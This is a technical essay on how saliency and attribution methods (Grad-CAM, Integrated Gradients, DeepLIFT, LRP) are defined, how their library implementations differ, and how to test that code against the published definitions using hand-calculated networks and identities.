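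Lerma and Lucas suggest that such a shift could also arise unintentionally, because the original and the altered network have the same loss. This seems unlikely to matter much after ordinary training. The derivative of the usual loss with respect to the logits sums to zero over the classes, so plain gradient descent doesn't change the average of the classes' last-layer weights, which starts near zero. Some experiments fit this. Wang and Wang also subtracted the average map of all other classes from each class's map, which removes any shared shift. On a VGG-16 trained to distinguish 200 bird species, the resulting maps looked almost the same as the ordinary logit maps. Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge (2025), in *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"*, found the same with their own code. The shared part of the logits was evidently small in these networks.

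### What each quantity explains

Lerma and Lucas also use the training loss to argue for explaining probabilities. With the loss $-\ln p^c$, the gradient of the loss is $-1/p^c$ times the gradient of the probability, so one probability map captures all of $x$'s effect on the loss for that image. A single logit map misses part of that effect because the loss also depends on the other logits. They generally favour probabilities, including for path-based methods such as Integrated Gradients, but make an exception for methods prone to vanishing gradients. They say Grad-CAM, for example, may do better with logits.

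The case for logits is older. Simonyan and colleagues used the logit when they generated images that maximise a class, because a program can raise a probability by lowering the scores of other classes. They also tried the probability, and the results were "not visually prominent". The same reasoning applies to heat maps. In the example, part of the 0.18 at the first location could come from evidence against the second class, and the number alone isn't enough to tell how much.

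Defenders of logits can also answer the argument from shifts by pointing out that the axiom of implementation invariance requires equal maps only for networks with equal outputs. If the output is the probability, the altered VGG-19 is equivalent to the original, and the logit map breaks the axiom. If the output is the logit, the two networks compute different functions, and a method that gave them the same map would be wrong.

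The logit map shows what raised the score for "boxer", while the probability map shows what favoured "boxer" over the other classes. Debugging a confusion between two breeds therefore requires the probability map. The logit map is usually better for finding the dog in the picture, since the dog's body may support both breeds equally and so cancel out in the probability map. The argument from shifts is a good reason to avoid logit maps only when the model comes from an untrusted source.

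### Experiments on the choice

Wang and Wang tested logit-based and probability-based Grad-CAM on bird photographs where the second most likely species had a probability above 0.1. They kept only the pixels that a map marked as positive for that species, blurred the rest, and measured the species' probability relative to that of the top species. This relative probability rose from 0.290 to 0.406 with the logit-based map and to 0.776 with the probability-based map. Eriksson and colleagues found increases from 0.288 to 0.461 and 0.759, respectively.

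The result holds up, but it doesn't show that probability maps are more correct, because the experiment measures the change in a probability, which only one of the two maps describes. In another of Wang and Wang's experiments, on nine networks, changing the pixels along the logit's gradient raised the logit, and changing them along the probability's gradient raised the probability, as expected from the definition of a gradient. Eriksson and colleagues confirmed this too, after learning from Wang and Wang that the limit on pixel changes had been 0.003, not the published 0.001. They couldn't reproduce the look of the heat maps, because the negative areas were much larger in their versions.

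In *Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2024) used a test that depends less on this choice. They trained networks to predict a chosen class whenever an image contained a planted pattern, so they knew which pixels caused the prediction. Then they restored the pixels that each map ranked highest and checked whether the network still predicted that class. Grad-CAM and a related method did better with probabilities, and methods that integrate gradients did better with logits. Both results are the opposite of what Lerma and Lucas advise. The differences shrank on datasets with more classes, which Yang and colleagues attribute to the softmax, although the datasets also differ in image size.

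### Error or declared variant

For a class, Grad-CAM's definition uses the score before the softmax as $y^c$. Differentiating the probability under the name Grad-CAM is therefore an implementation error, unless the documentation describes it as a variant. The same applies to the plain gradient map, whose definition also uses the logit. Selvaraju and colleagues do allow $y^c$ to be "any differentiable activation", such as a word in a caption, but that sentence extends Grad-CAM to other tasks and doesn't change the definition for a class.

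Wang and Wang ask researchers to state every time whether they are explaining the class score or the class probability, and Yang and colleagues do so for each type of method. Lerma and Lucas reported results for both in their study of Grad-CAM++. On a logarithmic scale, the average advantage of Grad-CAM++ over Grad-CAM with positive gradients was 0.06 with logits and 0.01 with probabilities. A reader who saw only one of these numbers could misjudge how much the methods differ.

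Checking whether the model's outputs sum to 1 shows whether it ends in a softmax, but not what the program differentiates, because some explanation libraries remove the last activation first. The two-location network gives a direct answer:

| Quantity differentiated | Map before the ReLU | Map after the ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| Logit | 2, 3 | 2, 3 |
| Probability | 0.18, −0.09 | 0.18, 0 |
| Logarithm of the probability | 0.2, −0.1 | 0.2, 0 |
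| Loss, $-\ln p^c$ | −0.2, 0.1 | 0, 0.1 |
| ReST | 2.2, 2.9 | 2.2, 2.9 |

Even if the program returns only rescaled maps, the logit and probability maps are easy to tell apart because they peak at different locations.

On any other classifier, one can compute the map for every class, before the ReLU and any rescaling, and add them up. Probability maps sum to zero at every location, apart from rounding, because the probabilities always sum to 1. Logit maps generally don't; in the example they sum to $(2, 7)$. A second check is to add a constant to the target class's bias, which leaves the logit map unchanged but changes the size of the probability map.

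In Keras, building the model with `classifier_activation=None` removes the softmax and restores the published definition. Taking the logarithm of the probability does not undo the softmax, because the other logits remain in $\ln p^c = y^c - \ln\sum_k e^{y^k}$. The log-probability map is the probability map divided by $p^c$, which explains why Lerma and Lucas could barely see a difference between the two in their Grad-CAM pictures.

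## Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation

Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) each give every input feature a signed score, and the scores should add up to a specific total. For Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT, that total is the change in the network's output between a baseline and the input, while for LRP it is the output itself. Guided Backpropagation and Grad-CAM have no such total to check against.

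The total can also show whether a program explained the logit or the probability, because the two usually change by different amounts. Sundararajan and colleagues define Integrated Gradients for outputs between 0 and 1, which suggests a probability, but they state the sum property for any real-valued output, so it also applies to a map of the logit.

### The definitions

For an input $x$, a baseline $\bar x$ and an output $F$, the Integrated Gradients score of input $i$ is

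$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (x_i-\bar x_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(\bar x+\alpha(x-\bar x))}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha, \qquad \sum_i \mathrm{IG}_i = F(x)-F(\bar x).$$

The second equation is the completeness property. It follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus and holds for networks built from ReLUs, sigmoids and pooling, even though the gradients of these networks jump at some points.

DeepLIFT avoids the integral by using the ratio of finite differences described earlier. For a nonlinearity $f$ that receives $\bar z$ at the baseline and $z$ at the actual input, its Rescale rule gives the multiplier

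$$m = \frac{f(z)-f(\bar z)}{z-\bar z}$$

Linear layers use their weights as multipliers. The program multiplies the multipliers along each path from output to input, adds the products, and multiplies the sum by $x_i - \bar x_i$. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) prove in *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks* that this equals an ordinary backward pass with $m$ in place of the derivative $f'(z)$. A programmer can therefore implement DeepLIFT with backward hooks.

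LRP starts from the output value, called the relevance of the output neuron, and passes it down layer by layer. If neuron $j$ has relevance $R_j$, the basic rule sends neuron $i$ in the layer below the share

$$r_{i\leftarrow j} = \frac{x_i w_{ij}}{z_j}R_j, \qquad z_j = b_j+\sum_k x_k w_{kj},$$

where $b_j$ is the bias, and each neuron adds up the shares it receives.

The three-unit network used earlier for Guided Backpropagation can illustrate all three methods once its hidden units have biases of 1, 0 and 0.5. The weight rows are still $(1,0)$, $(1,1)$ and $(1,-1)$, and the output is still $4h_1 - h_2 + 3h_3$. At $x = (1,2)$, the hidden units receive 2, 3 and −0.5, so the output is $8 - 3 + 0 = 5$. At the baseline $(0,0)$, they receive 1, 0 and 0.5, so the output is $4 - 0 + 1.5 = 5.5$.

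For DeepLIFT, the multipliers of the three ReLUs are $1/1 = 1$, $3/3 = 1$ and $(0-0.5)/(-0.5-0.5) = 0.5$. The signals below the ReLUs are 4, −1 and 1.5, which the linear layer turns into $4(1,0) - 1(1,1) + 1.5(1,-1) = (4.5, -2.5)$. Multiplying by the input gives $(4.5, -5)$.

Integrated Gradients gives the same attributions here as DeepLIFT's Rescale rule. With only one hidden layer, each unit's input changes at a constant rate along the straight line from the baseline to the input, so the unit's average slope equals the Rescale ratio. In deeper networks the two methods generally differ.

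LRP splits the relevance of 5 into 8, −3 and 0 for the hidden units. The first unit's input of 2 comes half from $x_1$ and half from the bias, so each gets 4. The second unit's −3 splits into −1 for $x_1$ and −2 for $x_2$.

| Method | Scores | Sum | Amount to divide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 4.5, −5 | −0.5 | 5 − 5.5 = −0.5 |
| DeepLIFT (Rescale) | 4.5, −5 | −0.5 | 5 − 5.5 = −0.5 |
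| LRP (basic rule) | 3, −2 | 1 | 5, of which the bias holds 4 |

When a network has biases, LRP assigns them a share of the output, so a correct LRP program fails a test that compares the sum of its scores with the output unless the test also counts the biases' shares.

### LRP and gradient times input

The plain gradient of this network at $(1,2)$ is $(3,-1)$. Multiplying it by the input gives $(3,-2)$, the same as LRP. Ancona and colleagues prove that the two methods always agree under the basic rule if all nonlinearities are ReLUs. In their formulation, LRP replaces the derivative at each nonlinearity with $f(z)/z$. For a ReLU, this ratio equals the derivative, since both are 1 when $z$ is positive and 0 when it is negative.

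The network may have biases, provided the denominator $z_j$ includes them. LRP also equals DeepLIFT with a zero baseline if the network has no biases and every nonlinearity outputs 0 for an input of 0. The biases in the example break this second equality, because the third unit is active at the baseline and inactive at the input.

Most programs add a stabiliser, since the basic rule divides by zero when $z_j = 0$. The ε-rule replaces the denominator $z_j$ with $z_j + \mathrm{sign}(z_j)\,\varepsilon$, which moves it further from zero whether it is positive or negative. The equality with gradient times input then holds only approximately, and only when ε is small. With ε = 1, the scores in the example shrink from $(3,-2)$ to about $(1.60,-1.25)$. Large values of ε are legitimate because they are used to suppress weak scores, but readers need to know the value.

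Ancona and colleagues' equation for the ε-rule puts the bias inside the sum over inputs, although their proof includes it only once. A program that follows the equation literally adds the bias once per input, which in the example would make the first unit's denominator 3 instead of 2. Their TensorFlow listing adds ε without the sign factor, so with ε = 0.01, a tanh unit with an input of −0.01 causes a division by zero.

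### LRP rules that depend on the layout of the network

"LRP" refers to a family of rules, and a program can apply a different one to each layer. For example, the PyTorch library Zennit has a preset that applies one rule to the first convolution, another (which favours positive contributions) to the other convolutions, and the ε-rule to fully connected layers. A map labelled only "LRP" is therefore hard to check.

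The α-β rule handles positive and negative contributions separately:

$$r_{i\leftarrow j} = \left(\alpha\frac{(x_iw_{ij})^+}{z_j^+}+\beta\frac{(x_iw_{ij})^-}{z_j^-}\right)R_j, \qquad z_j^{\pm}=(b_j)^{\pm}+\sum_k (x_kw_{kj})^{\pm}$$

The superscripts keep only the positive or only the negative part of a number, and $\alpha + \beta = 1$.

With this rule, the scores can depend on how the programmer divided a computation into layers. Suppose a neuron computes $x + 1$, and a batch normalisation layer (which rescales and shifts its input) then subtracts 1.5. At $x = 1$ the output is 0.5. With α = 1, the normalisation layer passes all 0.5 to the neuron, which splits it equally between $x$ and its bias, so $x$ gets 0.25. If the program merges the two layers into $x - 0.5$, the negative bias gets no share and $x$ gets 0.5.

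*Software for Dataset-wide XAI* (Anders, Neumann and colleagues, 2021) describes how Zennit temporarily converts a network to a standard form before applying the LRP rules, for example by merging each batch normalisation layer into the adjacent linear layer. Two programs that follow the α-β formula can therefore give different results on the same network if only one of them merges layers.

### Approximating the integral

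A program approximates the integral in Integrated Gradients by averaging gradients at $m$ points between the baseline and the input. Consider $f(x) = x^2$, with a baseline of 0 and an input of 1. The gradient is $2x$, and the exact score is $1^2 - 0^2 = 1$. The formula in Sundararajan and colleagues' paper takes the right-hand end of each step, which for ten steps gives

$$\frac{1}{10}\sum_{k=1}^{10} 2\cdot\frac{k}{10} = \frac{2}{100}\cdot 55 = 1.1.$$

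| Points used | 10 steps | 50 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Right-hand end of each step | 1.1 | 1.02 |
| Midpoint | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Left-hand end | 0.9 | 0.98 |

The right-hand sum is $1 + 1/m$ and the left-hand sum is $1 - 1/m$. The midpoint sum is exact here because the gradient is linear, but it is not exact for every function. For $f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x - 0.52)$, the exact score is 0.48, and ten midpoint steps give 0.5.

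None of these deviations is a bug. Sundararajan and colleagues report that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the sum within 5% of the exact total, though they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation network. In the three-unit network, 50 right-hand steps give $(4.44, -4.88)$, which sums to −0.44 instead of −0.5. The individual scores are off by only 1.3% and 2.4%, but the sum is off by 12% because the scores nearly cancel and leave a small total. A tolerance relative to the total would be too strict for this map.

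A bug can look like numerical integration error. If a loop runs from $k = 0$ to $k = 10$ but divides by 10, it adds up eleven gradients instead of ten. For $f(x) = x^2$, with a baseline of 0 and an input of 1, it gives 1.1, the same as a correct right-hand sum, because the gradient at 0 is 0. The error shrinks with more steps, as integration error does, so a convergence check doesn't reveal the bug. Testing $f(x) = x$ with the same baseline and input does, because any correct rule gives exactly 1 and the faulty loop gives 1.1.

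### Near-zero denominators in DeepLIFT

The Rescale multiplier is undefined when a unit receives the same input at the baseline and at the image. The rule then uses the derivative of the nonlinearity. For example, the unit $\tanh(1 + x_1 - x_2)$ receives 1 at both the baseline $(0,0)$ and the image $(1,1)$, so the ratio is 0/0. The derivative of tanh at 1 is about 0.42, so the scores are about $(0.42, -0.42)$. Code that sets the multiplier to zero instead returns $(0,0)$. Both pairs sum to 0, the correct total, so adding up the scores doesn't expose the mistake.

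Denominators that are tiny but not zero are harder to handle. If a tanh unit's input rises from 1 to the next 32-bit number, it changes by about $1.2\times10^{-7}$. The output lies between 0.5 and 1, where 32-bit numbers are half as far apart, so the computed change in output must be a whole number of these smaller steps. The multiplier can then be 0, 0.5 or 1, but not the correct value of about 0.42.

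A program therefore has to switch to the derivative below some threshold. Captum's DeepLIFT class uses $10^{-10}$ by default and suggests that users adapt it to the model's numerical precision. This default wouldn't trigger the switch in the tanh example, because the smallest possible change there is about a thousand times larger.

### The innsight comparison

The most detailed comparison of these methods across libraries is in *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight* (2023), in which Koenen and Wright test their R package, innsight, against five Python libraries. Innsight, deeplift and innvestigate build a copy of the network with the rules included, while Captum, Zennit and shap use hooks. Agreement between programs with such different designs is better evidence of correctness than agreement between two hook-based programs.

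Koenen and Wright used 32 small architectures. The fully connected ones had 10 inputs and a hidden layer of 64 units. The convolutional ones took 32 × 32 colour images and had one convolution with five filters, followed by max pooling, average pooling or neither. Each architecture used ReLU or tanh, with or without biases, and had one or five outputs. They randomly initialised each architecture 50 times, producing 1,600 untrained models, and fed each model 16 inputs drawn from a normal distribution.

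On these models, they compared the plain gradient, gradient times input, Integrated Gradients with 20 steps, three kinds of LRP rule and two DeepLIFT rules. They also included DeepSHAP, which averages DeepLIFT scores over many baselines, and used 32 baselines for it. They left out methods that draw random samples, because two programs' results would match only if both drew the same random numbers in the same order. For each map, they computed the mean absolute difference from innsight's result and accepted differences of up to $10^{-6}$ as rounding error.

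| Library | Version | Framework | Main cause of differences from innsight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Captum | 0.6.0 | PyTorch 1.13.1 | Rounding |
| Zennit | 0.5.0 | PyTorch 1.13.1 | Rounding |
| shap | 0.44.0 | PyTorch 1.13.1 | Max pooling in DeepSHAP |
| deeplift | 0.6.13 | TensorFlow 1.15 | Integration rule in Integrated Gradients |
| innvestigate | 2.0.2 | TensorFlow 2.10 | Biases in the α-β rule |

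Most results agreed within the tolerance. For LRP, Koenen and Wright first had to adjust for average pooling, where Captum and innvestigate always use the basic rule.

The Integrated Gradients results differed because deeplift uses the midpoint sum and innsight uses the right-hand sum. With 20 steps, these rules differ by 0.05 on $x^2$, which is 50,000 times the tolerance. Both are valid approximations, so we can learn little about either program from this comparison. It would have been informative if both programs had used the same rule or far more steps.

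For DeepSHAP, the results from shap differed mainly in networks with max pooling. The definition is awkward to apply there because the largest value in a region may be in one cell at the baseline and another at the input. Suppose a region of two cells contains $(0, 2)$ at the baseline and $(3, 1)$ at the input, so the pooled value rises from 2 to 3. According to Koenen and Wright, shap compares both maxima with the larger of the two, the "cross maximum", while innsight and Captum use each maximum separately. The cross maximum here is 3, which gives the first cell a score of 1 and the second 0. A rule that credits each maximum to its own cell would give 3 and −2, which also add up to the pooled value's increase of 1.

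The Rescale results contained outliers of up to $10^{-3}$. All outliers above the tolerance came from models with tanh, and Koenen and Wright attribute them to saturation. When tanh is close to 1 at both the baseline and the input, subtracting the two values loses most of their digits. Saturation alone doesn't seem to explain the largest outliers, because rounding changes the difference by only about $10^{-7}$. An error near $10^{-3}$ probably also requires a denominator of around $10^{-4}$. Repeating these cases in 64-bit precision would show whether rounding explains them.

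### The bias in innvestigate's α-β rule

The disagreement with innvestigate looks most like an implementation error. It was large and occurred only in models with biases. In an appendix, Koenen and Wright reduce it to a network with one input $x = 1$, a weight of 1 and a bias of −0.25, so the output is 0.75. The input's contribution is positive and the bias is negative, so they belong in different terms of the α-β rule:

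$$R_x = \left(\alpha\cdot\frac{1}{1+0}+\beta\cdot\frac{0}{0-0.25}\right)\cdot 0.75 = 0.75\,\alpha$$

This is 0.75 for α = 1 and 1.5 for α = 2, which matches innsight's output. innvestigate returns 1 and 2. Koenen and Wright suggest that innvestigate "probably" includes the bias in the positive part even though the bias is negative. This would produce innvestigate's values, because the positive denominator would then be $1 - 0.25 = 0.75$, and $\alpha\cdot\frac{1}{0.75}\cdot 0.75 = \alpha$. But they infer this from the program's output and do not point to a line of code.

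They call it a different "interpretation" of the bias's positive and negative parts. innvestigate's result is wrong under the formula above, which splits the bias by sign, unless its documentation declares a variant. The problem would not have shown up in networks without biases or under the basic rule, which doesn't split contributions by sign.

### Limits of the comparison

The study does not cover code for Guided Backpropagation or Grad-CAM. Its networks have only one layer of activations, so a program that chained multipliers incorrectly across several nonlinear layers could have passed. In the fully connected networks, Integrated Gradients and the Rescale rule are mathematically identical, as in the three-unit example. None of the networks include batch normalisation, where LRP programs may differ in whether they merge layers.

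Averaging the differences over a whole map can hide an error in a few places. The colour images have 3,072 input values, so a program could be wrong by 0.003 at one of them and stay below the tolerance. The maximum difference would be a stricter measure.

The results also apply to specific versions, and Captum's DeepLIFT code now does several things that may not match version 0.6.0:

- It uses the cross maximum for max pooling, which Koenen and Wright attributed to shap and not to Captum. Either Captum changed its rule, or the difference they observed had another cause.
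- It applies the Rescale rule to many functional calls, including `relu`, `gelu` and `softmax`. A comment in Captum's source explains that its earlier support relied on module hooks, which miss such calls.
- Its softmax rule returns the plain ratio, without the normalisation that Lee and colleagues found there.
- It has a rule for multiplying two quantities that both depend on the input.

The last addition addresses a problem that Ancona and colleagues illustrated with the function $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-1)\cdot\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)$. The output is 4 at $(3,2)$ and 0 at the baseline $(0,0)$. If a program uses the ordinary derivative for the multiplication, DeepLIFT gives each input a score of 4, so the scores sum to 8, twice the correct total. Captum's rule divides the change equally between the two factors, so each input gets 2. Recurrent networks with gates contain many such products, and Ancona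 and colleagues found that DeepLIFT failed to produce meaningful results on them.

Captum's DeepLIFT code has no rule for SiLU, the activation in EfficientNet, so it uses the function's ordinary derivative. The scores then generally don't sum to the difference between the model's outputs for the input and the baseline, but Captum reports the discrepancy only if the user sets `return_convergence_delta=True`.

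### What a sum check misses

Adding up the scores catches many of these mistakes. If DeepLIFT's hooks don't run on the three-unit network, the program returns $(3,-2)$, which sums to 1 instead of −0.5. But the check can't detect this failure in any ReLU network without biases and with a zero baseline, because DeepLIFT equals gradient times input there and the scores are still correct.

The check doesn't detect scores assigned to the wrong inputs. A program that swaps the two scores in the example returns $(-5, 4.5)$, which still has the correct sum of −0.5. A program that swaps the rows and columns of a square image returns a map reflected about the diagonal, also with the correct total.

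Code that follows the wrong path from baseline to input also preserves the total. Sundararajan and colleagues note that completeness holds for every smooth path, not just the straight line, and give the example of $\min(x_1, x_2)$ with baseline $(0,0)$ and input $(1,3)$. On the straight line $x_1$ is always the smaller value, so Integrated Gradients gives $(1,0)$. Code that raises $x_1$ first and then $x_2$ gives $(0,1)$, because the output rises only while $x_2$ is rising. Averaging over both orders, as the Shapley–Shubik method from economics does, gives $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$, and all three attributions sum to 1.

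A sign error in DeepLIFT's second rule, RevealCancel, can have the same effect. The rule separates the positive and negative changes in a unit's input, $\Delta^+$ and $\Delta^-$. It credits each with its average effect on the output, computed before and after adding the other. For the positive part this is

$$\tfrac12\big[f(\bar z+\Delta^+)-f(\bar z)\big]+\tfrac12\big[f(\bar z+\Delta^++\Delta^-)-f(\bar z+\Delta^-)\big].$$

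For a ReLU with $\bar z = 0$, $\Delta^+ = 3$ and $\Delta^- = -1$, the positive part gets a score of 2.5 and the negative part gets −0.5. If a programmer writes $\Delta^+$ instead of $\Delta^-$ in the last term, and makes the corresponding mistake for the negative part, two terms cancel and each part gets 1. The total is still 2, but the negative part, which lowered the output, now has a positive score.

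Ancona and colleagues define a property called Sensitivity-n, which requires the scores of any $n$ inputs to sum to the change in output when those inputs are set to zero. When $n$ is the total number of inputs, this is completeness with a zero baseline. Testing smaller values of $n$ as well makes the check stricter, but correct code can fail it. In the $\min$ example, Integrated Gradients correctly gives $x_2$ a score of 0, but setting $x_2$ to zero lowers the output from 1 to 0.

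Ancona and colleagues prove that the methods they studied, including all three here, satisfy Sensitivity-n for every $n$ only if the model is linear. On a linear model, they all give the same scores. For $2x_1 + 5x_2$ at $(1,1)$ with a zero baseline, the scores must be $(2,5)$, so a program that swaps the inputs fails. But a linear model can't test the Rescale rule or the path, because its slope is the same everywhere. The three-unit network, whose expected scores are $(4.5,-5)$, tests the Rescale rule, and the $\min$ function tests the path.

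## Tests that compare an implementation with its definition

Nobody knows what the correct saliency map for a photograph in VGG-16 looks like, so a tester can't compare a program's output with the right answer. Software engineers call this the test oracle problem, which Chen et al. (2022), in *Fairness Testing*, define as the challenge of distinguishing a system's desired behaviour from potentially incorrect behaviour for a given input. The problem is milder for saliency code than for most machine learning, because the published definition determines the correct map in any network small enough to work through by hand. In larger networks, it still determines how certain maps must relate to each other.

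A reasonable procedure has seven steps, starting with the specification and ending with reproducing a published figure. The early steps give the strongest evidence that the code follows the definition.

### Writing down the equation and the free choices

The tester first copies the equation and records every choice that the paper leaves open, such as the layer, the baseline and the treatment of an exact zero at a ReLU. One choice that is easy to overlook is how to combine a network's outputs into the single number that an attribution method needs. *Attribution Trickiness and DeepLiftShap Implementations*, a tutorial from the genomics software library tangermeme, explains a network that outputs 1,000 logits, one per DNA base pair. The tutorial multiplies each logit by its softmax probability and adds up the products.

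To differentiate a sum of logits weighted by their probabilities, a programmer has to decide whether the backward pass treats the probabilities as constants or differentiates them too. For two logits of 2 and 0, the probabilities are 0.88 and 0.12. Treating them as constants gives derivatives of 0.88 and 0.12 with respect to the logits. Differentiating them too gives 1.09 and −0.09, so the second one changes sign.

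Without a written specification, a programmer can explain away any later mismatch as a variant. Writing the specification proves nothing about the code, and tolerances don't apply because a choice either matches the specification or doesn't.

### Small networks calculated by hand

The three-unit network from the discussion of Guided Backpropagation has one ReLU layer, so it can't show whether a program handles several layers correctly. Adding a second ReLU layer with two units fixes this. The first unit applies ReLU to the old output, $4h_1 - h_2 + 3h_3$, and the second applies it to $h_2 - h_1$. The new output is the first unit minus the second.

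At $(1,2)$ the new units receive 1 and 2, so both are active, and their upstream signals are 1 and −1. Guided Backpropagation blocks the −1, so the lower layer receives only the old weights $(4,-1,3)$, and the map is $(4,0)$, as before. If the upper ReLUs follow the ordinary rule instead, the lower layer receives $(4,-1,3) - (-1,1,0) = (5,-2,3)$, and the map changes.

| ReLU layers that follow the guided rule | Map at (1, 2) |
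|---|---|
| Both | (4, 0) |
| Only the lower one | (5, 0) |
| Only the upper one | (3, −1) |
| Neither | (3, −2) |

A wrong result therefore also shows which layer the code missed. All the numbers are small integers, which 32-bit arithmetic represents exactly, so the tolerance should be zero. For networks with tanh or with averages that floating-point numbers can't represent exactly, 64-bit arithmetic and a relative tolerance of about $10^{-10}$ are reasonable. The tester should work out the expected map before running the program, because seeing the output first makes it tempting to interpret the definition to fit.

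Passing this test shows that the code follows the definition for the layers and settings in the small network, but other parts of the code may still be wrong. A bug report on GitHub describes an example in Captum's DeepLIFT. Between versions 0.5.0 and 0.6.0, the gradient that the code handles changed from a list-like object containing one array to the array itself. According to the report, the max-pooling rule still took the first element, which had been the whole array but was now only its first entry. A test without max pooling can't reveal this mistake, and one with a single input might not either.

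Small tests should therefore include a batch of two different inputs. For $(1,2)$ and $(2,1)$, the two-layer network should return $(4,0)$ and $(7,-3)$, while code that applies the first input's ReLU masks to both returns $(4,0)$ twice. An input of 2 × 3 pixels exposes swapped rows and columns. Explaining the second class exposes code that always uses the first class's index.

### Identities that follow from the definition

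A metamorphic relation is a known relation between a program's outputs for different inputs. According to *Using Machine Learning to Generate Test Oracles* (2021), such relations let testers infer expected results, and violations identify potential faults. Two examples are the CAM identity for Grad-CAM and the equality of Guided Backpropagation and the plain gradient in networks with non-negative upper weights. Testers can check both on hundreds of random networks without calculating any maps by hand.

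Three more relations are cheap to test:

- Doubling the last layer's weights and bias must double the plain gradient, Guided Backpropagation and Grad-CAM maps of a logit. A program that explains the probability or rescales its maps fails.
- In evaluation mode, the map for an image must not depend on the other images in the batch.
- Reordering a layer's feature maps, along with all the weights attached to them, must not change the result. This would have exposed the VGG-16 program that weighted only the first three of 512 feature maps.

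Doubling is exact in floating-point arithmetic, so that test needs no tolerance. For the other two, a reasonable tolerance for each score in 32-bit precision is about $10^{-5}$ times the map's largest absolute score. A program that returns zeros everywhere passes all three tests, so these tests can't replace the hand-calculated networks.

A metamorphic relation used to test an implementation must follow from the method's definition, not from an idea of what a good explanation does. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) instead uses relations to evaluate explanations. It considers several trained models with similar test loss, changes single input features, and treats the absence of an expected change as a sign of an unfaithful explanation, so a correct implementation of an unfaithful method can fail the test.

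### Sums where the method promises them

Completeness gives Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT, though not Guided Backpropagation or Grad-CAM, a check that works on any network, including the real one.

The tolerance should be relative to the sum of the absolute scores, because positive and negative scores can nearly cancel. In the earlier example of Integrated Gradients with 50 steps, the gap was 12% of the total but 0.6% of the sum of the absolute scores, which is a normal amount of integration error. DeepLIFT has no integration error, so any gap should be due only to rounding.

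The sum can also reveal a fault elsewhere in the program. If hooks from Guided Backpropagation are still active on the three-unit network with biases, Integrated Gradients returns $(5.5,-3)$, which sums to 2.5. But the check does not detect errors that preserve the total, such as a wrong path or swapped inputs.

### A second implementation

The tester should give both programs the same weights and the same preprocessed array, not just the same image file, because libraries crop and scale images differently. The tester should then compare the logits before the maps. If the logits differ, the maps are for different functions, and comparing them is pointless.

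For the maps themselves, the limit of $10^{-6}$ that Koenen and Wright used suits small, shallow networks. Gradients in deep networks can be much larger or smaller, so the relative limit for identities works better there. The comparison should use the raw arrays, since rescaling or rank correlation would hide a difference of a constant factor.

Two implementations that agree on the tested inputs may both be wrong. They may even run the same code. For example, FoXAI, another explanation library, imports Captum's class in its module *Guided backprop*, so comparing the two does not test whether the ReLU rule is correct. A port can also copy mistakes from the original. According to comments in SignXAI's PyTorch code, its ReLU rule exactly matches the one in the library's TensorFlow version. That rule is correct, but an exact port would have reproduced any error in it.

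Separately written programs can contain the same error. Captum attaches hooks to ReLU modules, while MONAI temporarily replaces modules with its own. Neither method affects a ReLU that the model calls as a function, so both can produce the same wrong map. Two programmers can also misread an ambiguous sentence in the definition in the same way.

Broad comparisons can also miss narrow faults. Koenen and Wright tested Captum 0.6.0, the version covered by the GitHub report about max pooling, and found that its DeepSHAP results largely matched their own. If the report is right, the fault it describes had little effect on the networks they tested.

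When two programs disagree, the comparison alone doesn't show which one is wrong. Testing both on a small network whose correct saliency values are known is a better way to decide than taking a majority vote among libraries, because several libraries may have copied the same code.

### Checks on the real model

Code can pass all the tests so far and still fail on the model it is meant to explain, for example because that model calls one ReLU as a function. In the PyTorch forum thread *Backward hook not called*, a user working on Guided Backpropagation noticed that the input gradient was the same with and without the hook. Comparing the two gradients shows whether the hooks have any effect, but a difference doesn't prove that they cover every layer.

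To check that the code applies the guided rule to every ReLU, the tester can record the signal that each ReLU passes down during the guided backward pass. If a signal contains a negative value, the code has missed that ReLU. A missed ReLU can still pass the check if it receives no negative signals at active units, so the check should use several images.

The saliency code must also leave the model unchanged. A plain gradient computed before and after the code runs should match to the last digit on a processor that repeats its calculations exactly. The tester should also compare the weights, the number of hooks and the training mode. In training mode, batch normalisation layers update their stored averages on every forward pass, even though no weight changes. These checks show that the code modified the intended layers and then undid its changes, but not that it applied the right rule.

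### Published figures and plausible pictures

Reproducing a published figure tests the whole pipeline, including cropping, colour channels and the overlay on the photograph. A misplaced or reflected heat map is often easier to see in a picture than in an array. However, a published figure has already been rescaled and mapped to colours, and its authors may have used different weights or averaged several maps, so no numerical tolerance makes sense. If the authors publish the array behind the figure, the tester can compare numbers instead.

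A plausible-looking map is much weaker evidence, since even a faulty map usually shows the outline of the object, but many people have little other evidence to rely on. In a survey reported in *Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods* (2026), 41.9% of respondents did not know how to check the quality of an explanation, and 11.6% said they had not evaluated correctness but expected the explanations to be correct because the explanations matched their expectations. Judging maps this way is particularly risky when the network relies on something unexpected, since a correct map would then look wrong.

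### Which test catches which error

A dash in the table means that the method's definition does not require its attributions to add up to a particular value. "Identity" covers the relations above and the agreement of Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT and LRP on linear models.

| Error | Small network | Identity | Sum | Second program | Real model | Figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeconvNet's rule used for Guided Backpropagation | Yes | Yes | – | Yes | No | Perhaps |
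| Hooks miss a functional ReLU | If it has one | No | – | If it reaches functions | Yes | Rarely |
| Grad-CAM uses only positive gradients | Yes | With negative weights | – | Yes | No | Rarely |
| Grad-CAM skips the averaging | With a flattened layer | No | – | Yes | No | Rarely |
| Probability explained instead of the logit | With two classes | Yes | For Integrated Gradients | Yes | No | Rarely |
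| Integrated Gradients adds one gradient too many | If linear | Yes | With few steps | With the same step rule | No | No |
| Integrated Gradients follows the wrong path | With the min function | No | No | Yes | No | Rarely |
| Rows and columns swapped | Yes | On a linear model | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Guided hooks stay on the model | If run twice | No | For a later map | On a fresh copy | Yes | No |
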